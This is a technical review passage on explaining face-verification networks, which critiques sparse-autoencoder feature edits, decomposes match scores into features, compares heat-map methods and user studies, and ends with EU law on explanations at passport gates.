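The number of active features can't support the claim, because it ignores how strongly each feature is active. Suppose three features have the values 1.7, 3.0 and 5.0 before an edit, and 0, 6.0 and 1.0 after it. The count drops by only one, although the two features that stayed active changed a lot. The count also stays the same if one feature switches on and another switches off.

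The number of active features hardly depends on the face. Photographs of bearded men had 942 active features on average, with a standard deviation of 1. Photographs of people in caps and people with bindis had the same average, with even smaller deviations. Replacing a bearded man with a woman wearing a bindi would therefore barely change the count, though the two templates would have little in common. The feature for bald white men comes from a TopK autoencoder, which keeps the number of active features nearly constant by design.

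The template similarities suggest that much more changed. Assume for the moment that the beard feature's dictionary vector has length 1. The original templates have an average length of 21.8. Setting the feature from 1.67 to 0 and changing nothing else would move such a template by 1.67. Even if the movement were in the direction that turns the template most, the cosine similarity would be

√(1 − (1.67 / 21.8)²) ≈ 0.997

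The measured similarity is 0.73. From this and the two average lengths, 21.8 before the edit and 22.3 after it, the distance between the templates follows:

√(21.8² + 22.3² − 2 × 21.8 × 22.3 × 0.73) ≈ 16

The edit therefore moved the template about ten times as far as the beard feature alone would explain.

Rot and colleagues don't state the length of their dictionary vectors, however. Many autoencoders fix this length at 1. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of neural networks for physics problems, explains that a feature's value then measures unambiguously how strongly its direction is present. Otherwise, an autoencoder could double the length of every vector and halve every value without changing its reconstructions.

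Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) note in *Jumping Ahead*, the paper that introduced JumpReLU autoencoders, that a penalty on the size of the values would encourage this trick. They penalise the number of active features instead, so they don't need to fix the length of the vectors. The features for beards, caps and bindis all come from JumpReLU autoencoders, and their vectors may have any length.

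FaceMINT's published settings give another reason to doubt the figure of 0.997 for the standard autoencoder. In one run on AdaFace, that autoencoder's feature values add up to only 9.1 per template, yet the reconstruction is almost perfect. If each feature's vector had length 1, the reconstruction could be at most 9.1 long, but the AdaFace templates in the editing study are about 20 long. So either the vectors are longer than 1 or the software rescales the templates first. Either would invalidate the 0.997 figure, and the JumpReLU autoencoder's figure may be invalid for the same reason.

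A rougher estimate avoids the problem. The JumpReLU code for an AdaFace template has 941 active features with an average value of 1.95. If their vectors have similar lengths and point in unrelated directions, their sum is about √941, or 31, times as long as a typical contribution, so a typical feature contributes about 3 percent of the template's length, whatever the scale. The beard feature's value of 1.67 is slightly below average, so switching it off should move the template by a little under 3 percent of its length, but the edit moved it by 74 percent.

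The beard vector would have to be about 25 times as long as a typical vector to explain that by itself. The estimate would be too low if many large contributions cancelled each other out. Still, it is very unlikely that only the named feature changed.

The label could still be right. Removing a beard uncovers the chin and jaw, and the network may use many features to record both the beard and what is under it. The edited photographs also still score well above the match thresholds Rot and colleagues give, 0.25 for AdaFace and 0.2 for SwinFace, so both networks would usually still accept them as the same person. But the results don't show that the autoencoder keeps the beard separate from everything else.

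Listing every feature whose value changed, and by how much, would show whether an edit changed only the beard feature. Another test would need only the templates, not the length of any vector. If an edit only switches off the beard feature, it must move all sixteen templates parallel to that feature's dictionary vector. If the templates move in different directions, other features have changed too.

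### Editing the template

Instead of changing the face, a researcher can change the feature itself. Stevens and colleagues did this with general vision networks. They rewrite the network's internal vector x as a sparse code, change one feature's value, turn the code back into a vector and add back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct. If the feature's value goes from f to f′ and its dictionary vector is d, the result is

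x′ = x + (f′ − f) d

so the edit keeps everything else in x, even if the autoencoder is inaccurate. When they suppressed a "blue feathers" feature in a picture of a blue jay, the classifier's answer changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue.

A face network has no species to name, only a template. Todorov and colleagues therefore edit the template and use a decoder network to turn the result into a picture. They scale the dictionary vector to length 1, written d̃, and compute

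x′ = (x + α d̃) / ‖x + α d̃‖

where α is the strength of the edit and the division returns the template to length 1. For example, take the template (0.6, 0.8), the direction (0.8, −0.6) and α = 0.4. The sum is (0.92, 0.56), and dividing by its length of 1.08 gives (0.85, 0.52). The cosine similarity with the original is 0.93.

Todorov and colleagues used CLIP to score how well a picture fits a concept. They measured the effect as the score of the picture decoded from the edited template minus the score of the picture decoded from the original template. They wrote five phrases for the presence of the concept and five for its absence, none of which they had used to find the feature. They averaged the results over all 100 ways of choosing three phrases from each set.

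For "bald", they edited the templates of 100 photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard test collection. At α = 0.2, the average gain was 0.20 for both convolutional networks, 0.11 for the AdaFace transformer and 0.04 for the CosFace transformer. At α = 0.4, the gains rose to 0.53 for the 50-layer AdaFace network, 0.50 for ArcFace, 0.49 for the AdaFace transformer and 0.28 for the CosFace transformer. Adding more of the vector thus made the decoded faces look balder in all four networks.

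The similarity between the original and edited templates stayed at about 0.93 for α = 0.4, almost entirely because the step was small. If the added direction is perpendicular to the template, the similarity is 1/√(1 + α²), which is 0.93 for α = 0.4. Most directions in a 512-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular to any given template, so a random one would give about the same similarity. The high similarity is therefore no evidence that the feature is separate from identity.

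### Two decoders, and what they may add

A bald head in a decoded image might come from the decoder rather than from the edited template, so Todorov and colleagues decoded the same edited ArcFace templates with two very different networks.

*Deep Face Decoder* (Križaj, Plesh and colleagues, 2024) introduced a decoder trained to reproduce the original photograph from its template. Its loss compares the pixels, edges and higher-level content of the two pictures. The decoder still has to fill in whatever the template has lost, and the guess that minimizes squared pixel error is an average of all the faces that fit the template.

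Paraperas Papantoniou, Lattas and colleagues (2024) built the other decoder, Arc2Face, from Stable Diffusion, a general image generator that normally works from text. They replaced one word in the phrase "photo of a person" with the template and retrained the generator on about 21 million enlarged photographs of a million people. Arc2Face produces a sharp, realistic face, so it has to invent much of the detail.

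The table shows the gains for one example template per concept, with the smaller of the two gains first:

| Concept | Strength α | Template similarity | Gains with the two decoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 0.2 | 0.981 | 0.32 and 0.94 |
| Overweight | 0.4 | 0.928 | 0.28 and 0.44 |
| Gray beard | 0.6 | 0.860 | 0.68 and 0.81 |
| Sunglasses | 0.3 | 0.957 | 0.27 and 0.36 |

Both decoders moved every face towards the concept, and the average curves for 100 templates show the same trend. This makes it less likely that the effect is an artifact of one decoder. However, the size of the effect differed, and the gain for smiling was about three times as large with one decoder as with the other.

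Both decoders can still make the same mistake, because they learned from photographs of real people, in which certain traits go together. Suppose a direction in the template records only aged skin, and grey beards are much more common among the older men in the training photographs. Increasing this direction may well make a decoder draw a grey beard, since faces with such templates often have one. CLIP's score for "gray beard" would then rise sharply, although the feature responds only to skin. Editing the template therefore tests what a direction causes the decoder to draw, which can include traits that are only correlated with what the direction records.

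CLIP selects the photographs that define the concept and also scores these pictures. Arc2Face also contains a text encoder from CLIP, which Paraperas Papantoniou and colleagues retrained to accept face templates. Using new phrases guards against a result that depends on particular wording, but not against errors in CLIP itself. Human judges who didn't know which picture came from the edited template would provide an independent check.

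Todorov and colleagues report only the gain for the concept they searched for. To test whether the "bald" vector is specific, they could also score the pictures for "old" and "male", and try random vectors of the same strength. If a random vector made faces look almost as bald, the label would have little support. If the "bald" vector also raised the score for "male", the label would be too narrow.

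Todorov and colleagues compare SCOUT with StyleCLIP and W+ Adapter, two methods that edit a picture instead of a template. For "bald", the highest gains were similar, at 0.92 for SCOUT, 0.96 for StyleCLIP and 0.88 for W+ Adapter. The similarity to the original template was 0.91 for SCOUT, 0.49 for StyleCLIP and 0.55 for W+ Adapter. Todorov and colleagues conclude that SCOUT preserves identity better, but the similarity figures don't measure the same thing. For StyleCLIP and W+ Adapter, the face network computes a new template from the edited picture. SCOUT's 0.91 compares the original template directly with one the researchers altered by a small step.

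SCOUT never runs its decoded pictures back through the face network. Doing so would make the comparison fairer and test the label. If the vector stands for baldness, the "bald" feature should rise in the new template. If a decoder had added wrinkles along with a grey beard, features that respond to age would probably rise too.

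## From labelled features to one accept or reject decision

To find out whether a labelled feature mattered in a particular comparison of two photographs, a researcher has to trace its effect from the two templates to the match score.

### Writing the score as a sum over features

A sparse autoencoder makes this possible because it turns each template into a sum. For two templates p and q,

p = Σ fᵢ dᵢ + r  and  q = Σ gⱼ dⱼ + s

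where fᵢ and gⱼ are the feature values in the two codes, dᵢ is the dictionary vector of feature i, and r and s are the remainders, the parts that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. The decoder's constant offset counts here as one more feature, with a value of 1 in every photograph. Multiplying the two sums gives

p · q = Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢ gⱼ (dᵢ · dⱼ) + Σᵢ fᵢ (dᵢ · s) + Σⱼ gⱼ (r · dⱼ) + r · s

and dividing by ‖p‖ ‖q‖ turns this into the match score. The double sum has one term for every pair of features, one from each photograph. All the other terms involve a remainder, so no label describes them fully.

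The sum is easiest to read if the dictionary vectors have length 1 and stand at right angles to one another. Then dᵢ · dⱼ is zero for any two different features, and only features active in both photographs add to the score. In the following example, both templates have length 1, the remainders stand at right angles to the dictionary vectors, and the threshold is 0.4:

| Part of the template | Photograph 1 | Photograph 2 | Product |
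|---|---|---|---|
| Beard | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.28 |
| Eyeglasses | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Baseball cap | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Remainder | length 0.65 | length 0.62 | 0.08 or −0.03 |
| Match score | | | 0.45 or 0.34 |

The two shared features add up to 0.37, just short of the threshold, so the decision depends on the remainders. The system accepts the pair if their product is 0.08 and rejects it if the product is −0.03. A list of the shared features would be the same in both cases.

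The cap adds nothing to the sum, but it lowers the score in the rejected case. The score is the sum divided by length, and the cap accounts for 0.36 of the second template's squared length. Without the cap, that template would have length 0.8, and the score would be 0.34 / 0.8 = 0.425, high enough to be accepted. Ranking the features by their products would put the cap last, even though removing it would reverse the decision.

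Feature values are never negative, so as long as the dictionary vectors are perpendicular, each feature adds zero or more to the sum. Two strangers then get a low score only because their templates have little in common. Explaining a rejection therefore means identifying features that only one of the photographs has, which is harder than listing the features both share.

### Why the shares are ambiguous

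Real dictionary vectors overlap, since a 512-dimensional space can hold at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions. Suppose one template is (1, 0) and the other is (0.6, 0.8), which gives a score of 0.6. The dictionary contains (1, 0), labelled "beard", and (0.6, 0.8), labelled "older man". Each template has one active feature, and they share none. The whole score comes from the overlap between "beard" and "older man", and the arithmetic gives no basis for attributing it to one rather than the other.

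Another training run might have learned the feature (0, 1), "grey hair", instead of "older man". The second template would then be 0.6 times "beard" plus 0.8 times "grey hair", and the beard, now a shared feature, would account for the entire 0.6. The explanation would change even though the photographs, templates and score stayed the same.

Shapley values are one way to divide the credit. *Explaining Deep Face Algorithms through Visualization*, by John, Balasubramanian and Jawahar, describes them as a rule from game theory that shares a payout among players according to what each contributes. If the features are the players and the double sum is the payout, the rule splits each overlap equally, so "beard" and "older man" get 0.3 each. This divides the credit within one dictionary, but the beard would still get 0.3 with one dictionary and 0.6 with the other.

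In SCOUT's dictionaries, two vectors overlap by about 0.05 on average, but with 32 active features per photograph, the double sum has 1,024 terms. If all feature values were equal and the overlaps had random signs, the overlaps would typically add or subtract nearly as much as two shared features. That effect is minor when two photographs share twenty features but substantial when they share only two. FaceMINT's codes have about 400 active features, so the sum has about 160,000 terms.

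The remainders are the larger problem for SCOUT. In two of its four networks, the reconstruction cosine is about 0.77, so about 40 percent of the template's squared length is missing from the code. The product r · s alone could then lie anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4, while Rot and colleagues give a match threshold of 0.25 for AdaFace.

If the remainders of two photographs were unrelated, their product would usually be tiny, around 0.02. For two photographs of the same person they are probably related, because a small dictionary is likely to miss the fine differences that distinguish individuals. A simple check would be to compare each pair's score with the score of its two reconstructions, but Todorov and colleagues don't report this comparison.

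### Pushing one feature at a time

Another approach is to change a feature and see whether the decision changes. Todorov and colleagues did this for every feature in SCOUT's dictionaries, using LFW, whose standard test has 3,000 same-person pairs. For each network, they chose the threshold that accepts 1 percent of different-person pairs and kept it fixed. They then added one dictionary vector to one template of each pair, at the high strength of α = 1, left the other template alone, and counted the rejections. The table gives the false non-match rate in percent:

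| Network | Unedited | Average feature | Worst feature | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaFace, 50 layers | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| ArcFace, 100 layers | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| AdaFace, ViT | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| CosFace, Swin | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.47 |

The largest rise, 0.50 percentage points, is 15 of the 3,000 pairs. No single tested feature determines many matches, which fits earlier evidence that networks spread identity information widely across the template.

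But the test was easy. A step of α = 1 in a direction unrelated to either face turns the template by 45 degrees and divides the score by about 1.41. At a threshold of 0.2, only pairs that had scored between 0.2 and 0.28 would newly be rejected, and LFW has few same-person pairs with such low scores. NIST's border test accepts one different-person pair in a million rather than one in a hundred, so it needs a higher threshold. If that threshold were 0.4, every pair that had scored between 0.4 and 0.57 would newly be rejected.

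The figures are therefore small partly because most LFW pairs lie far above a lenient threshold. A random vector would probably cause about as many errors as the average feature, though Todorov and colleagues include no such control. The worst feature caused errors on only 6 to 10 more pairs than the average one, and probably only those extra errors depend on what the feature represents.

The sweep also only adds features and never removes one that both photographs share. In the example above, removing the beard from both templates would lower the accepted score from 0.45 to 0.26 and reverse the decision.

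Todorov and colleagues also don't report how the edits affected different-person pairs. Suppose two strangers score 0.1, and along some feature's direction the second template has a value of 0.5 and the first has 0. Adding that direction to the first template at α = 1 raises the score to (0.1 + 0.5) / 1.41 = 0.42. So one strong shared feature could cause a false match even if no feature causes many false rejections.

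### Heat maps for a given pair

Most research on explaining single decisions produces heat maps without using features. The method closest to the sum above is xSSAB, which Huber, Luu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Efficient Explainable Face Verification based on Similarity Score Argument Backpropagation*. It splits the score into 512 products, one for each template unit, and compares each with the threshold divided by 512. Products above that value count as arguments for a match and the rest as arguments against it. The method backpropagates each group's gradients to the pixels to make two maps, then subtracts one from the other. The resulting map shows similar and dissimilar areas in different colours.

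How the score splits between units depends on the template's axes, which are largely arbitrary. For the short templates (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), both products are 0.48. With a threshold of 0.4, each unit's share of the threshold is 0.2, so both units count towards a match. After the 45-degree rotation from the first section, the products are −0.02 and 0.98, so one unit now counts against a match. The score is still 0.96, but the map would show a new dissimilar area.

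*Explainable Face Verification via Feature-Guided Gradient Backpropagation* (Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi, 2024) presents a method, FGGB, that computes a separate gradient map for each of the 512 units. It scales the maps to the same overall strength so that units with vanishing gradients still count, then sums them, weighting each by how far its unit's product is above or below the threshold. The resulting maps are less noisy, but they also depend on the axes.

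*Towards Visual Saliency Explanations of Face Verification* (Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi, 2023) presents CorrRISE, a method that needs no access to the network's weights. The program covers parts of one photograph with ten random patches, compares it with the other photograph to get a similarity score, and repeats this with 500 different masks. For every pixel, it then calculates the correlation between the pixel's visibility and the score. If the score tends to be high when the left eye is visible, the left eye counts as similar. As a check, the researchers gave the network random weights, and the maps of these correlations became meaningless, as they should.

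*FAME* (Zhang and Günther, 2026) works like activation maximisation in reverse. It starts from one of the two photographs and changes it in up to 500 small steps to lower the match score. The map shows where the pixels changed most. To find dissimilar areas, the program raises the score instead. CorrRISE and FAME use only the score, so rotating the templates doesn't affect them.

Doh, Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Human Concepts and Computer Vision for Explainable Face Verification*, use named regions instead of pixels. They blank out the same region, such as the nose, in both photographs and measure how much the similarity score changes, correcting for the region's size. If the score falls, the region had made the photographs more alike. In a later test with two nearly identical photographs, one with the eyes closed, the method marked the eyes as dissimilar and the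 rest of the face as similar.

### How researchers score the maps

Huber and colleagues built a test in which they knew what caused the errors. They pasted 27 small patches of a stranger's face into one photograph of each same-person pair in LFW, and patches of the other face into one photograph of each different-person pair. Error rates rose from at most 0.5 percent to between 43 and 66 percent. They then restored the original pixels in the areas the map marked as causing the errors, 5 percent at a time, and measured how quickly the errors disappeared.

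xSSAB clearly beat a random choice of pixels but did worse than xFace, an older method that systematically covers parts of the image. On ArcFace, the area under the curve of false non-matches was 12.6 for xSSAB, between 5.3 and 7.8 for three versions of xFace, and 17.0 for random pixels, where lower is better. xFace took about 12 seconds per map, however, and xSSAB took 0.24. At a passport gate, that difference could matter more than the accuracy.

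The more common test uses deletion and insertion scores, which Lu and colleagues adapted to face verification in their CorrRISE study. For deletion, a program blacks out the pixels that the map ranks as most important, step by step across a whole test set, and measures verification accuracy after each step. Accuracy drops early if the map is good, so a lower score is better. Insertion starts from a blank picture and adds the most important pixels first, so accuracy should rise early and a higher score is better.

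For similar regions, the best methods are close. On pairs of frontal and profile photographs, with the largest of three networks, Zhang and Günther measured these scores:

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| FAME | 55.8 | 96.2 |
| CorrRISE | 56.3 | 96.1 |
| FGGB | 58.7 | 90.9 |

On blurry surveillance pictures taken from far away, CorrRISE had the better deletion score and FAME the better insertion score. The deletion test covers parts of the face, as CorrRISE does, which may help CorrRISE. FAME never covers anything, so its equally good scores are somewhat more impressive, but Zhang and Günther describe FAME as relatively slow. They also had to rebuild FGGB from its published description because its code wasn't available.

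The methods differ much more in how well they map dissimilar regions. In the FGGB study, the deletion scores for such maps on LFW were 44.0 for FGGB, 49.7 for xSSAB and 81.4 for CorrRISE. Zhang and Günther doubt that it always makes sense to look for these regions, because it is hard to say which parts of two different faces should be the most dissimilar. The sum over features gives another reason for doubt. If two strangers get a low score because their templates share little, there may be no particular region responsible. When the system rejects two photographs of the same person, something specific has often changed, and a map of it is more likely to be useful.

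Even an accurate map may be hard to interpret one location at a time. Zhang and Günther found that in deep face networks, values at the top edge of an internal feature map depended on the centre of the face as well as the pixels beneath them. Doh and colleagues altered single parts of a face and found that unaltered regions sometimes changed to dissimilar. They suggest that the network processes the face as a whole.

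### Adding labels to the maps

Heat maps and feature labels complement each other, because a map shows where the model responds and a label suggests what it responds to. FGGB would be the easiest heat-map method to extend with labels. A program could compute one gradient map for each active sparse feature instead of each unit, and weight it by that feature's share of the score. The output would be a short table listing each feature's label, share of the score and map, such as "beard, 0.28, chin and cheeks". The maps would also no longer depend on the template's axes, because rotating the templates rotates the dictionary vectors with them.

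For a feature that is active in only one photograph, such as the cap, the program would again need the encoder's weighted sum before the cutoff is applied.

With CorrRISE, the program could reuse the same 500 masked photographs and correlate each pixel with a feature's value as well as with the score. The only extra work would be running the encoder. FAME could lower a feature's value instead of the match score, and Zhang and Günther already do something similar for single positions inside the network. Region removal could show which labelled features fall in value when the eyes are removed.

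Such combinations would also help check the labels. If the map for "baseball caps" highlighted the mouth, either the label or the map would be wrong. None of these studies does this, and a combined method would have the weaknesses of both parts, including labels that describe only a feature's strongest responses.

### Which explanations help people

Most user studies have measured which explanations people like. In *Found in Translation*, Doh, Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues (2025) surveyed 61 people, of whom 78 percent preferred a map of named face regions and 12 percent a conventional heat map. One of the dissenters didn't want a translation into human terms if it was less accurate about what the system does. The survey can't settle that objection, because it measured preference, not understanding. Most participants were young and highly educated, and the researchers recruited them partly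 through their own social media.

John and colleagues asked 101 people to choose between heat maps, reconstructions of the input from the network's internal values, and images from activation maximisation. Most preferred heat maps, and only those who had worked with both deep learning and explanation methods preferred the activation-maximisation images. The questions were about age, gender and expression, such as why a network put a person in his forties, so the result may not apply to face matching. It still suggests that a traveller would get little from a computed image of a feature, even if an engineer found it useful.

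In *Fast and Interpretable Face Identification for Out-Of-Distribution Data Using Vision Transformers* (2023), twenty-one graduate students judged whether two photographs showed the same person, with masks and sunglasses added to make the task difficult. Without an explanation, they were right 54.6 percent of the time, barely above the 53.3 percent expected from guessing. They reached 69.8 percent with heat maps from an ordinary convolutional network, and 74.0 and 75.2 percent with explanations from two methods that compare the faces patch by patch.

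The gain is large, but the maps may just have revealed the network's answer. A map with many bright areas suggests a match, and a participant who noticed this could do well without understanding anything about the faces. A comparison group that saw only the match score would have shown how much the maps added. A map that makes people agree with the system more often could even make it harder for an officer to catch the system's mistakes.

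Explanations in words carry a similar risk. *Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition* (2026) describes a case in which the models correctly listed similarities between two different people's faces but still reached the wrong decision, because many other people share those similarities. A list of labelled features could mislead in the same way. "Both photographs show a beard" may be true and may explain part of the score, but it is weak evidence that they show the same man.

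### What an examiner or a rejected traveller could learn

An examiner investigating a false match would benefit most from seeing how much of the score comes from labelled features. A full account of a score of 0.45 might attribute 0.05 to labelled features, 0.30 to unlabelled features and 0.10 to the remainders. Because few labels have been published so far, the labelled part would usually be small. If the feature labelled "young male Asians" made up much of that part, the examiner could test for demographic bias by checking how much the feature adds to the scores of other pairs of strangers from that group.

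The examiner should also distinguish a feature's share of the score from its value as evidence that two photographs show the same person. Suppose a feature fires on 1 photograph in 1,000. Two photographs of different people would both activate it about once in a million pairs. If it fires on 30 percent of the other photographs of anyone who has activated it once, two photographs of the same person would both activate it 300 times as often. If a feature fires on half of all photographs, two photographs of the same person can both activate it at most twice as often as two photographs of different people, however much the feature adds to the score.

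The most useful message to a rejected traveller would identify something they can change. In the cap example, the system could report that the camera picture activated a feature for caps that the passport photograph did not, and that without that activation the score would have been 0.425 instead of 0.34. This prediction assumes that taking off the cap changes only the cap feature, which FaceMINT's edited photographs make doubtful, but the traveller can test it by taking off the cap and trying again. If the rejection comes from many small differences spread over unnamed features, the system cannot give such advice, and a second photograph or a human check is more useful than an explanation.

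EU law gives the traveller only a limited right to such an account. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 15 entitles those affected to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case about credit checks, that this means an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, not just a complex formula. These rules may not apply if an officer makes the real decision after the gate refuses someone. Article 86 of the AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds a right to an explanation of significant decisions based on most of the high-risk systems listed in its Annex III. But the annex's entry on biometric identification excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm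 that people are who they claim to be, and its entry on border control excludes the verification of travel documents. One-to-one verification at a passport gate therefore generally falls outside Article 86, and neither law requires a heat map or a list of features.
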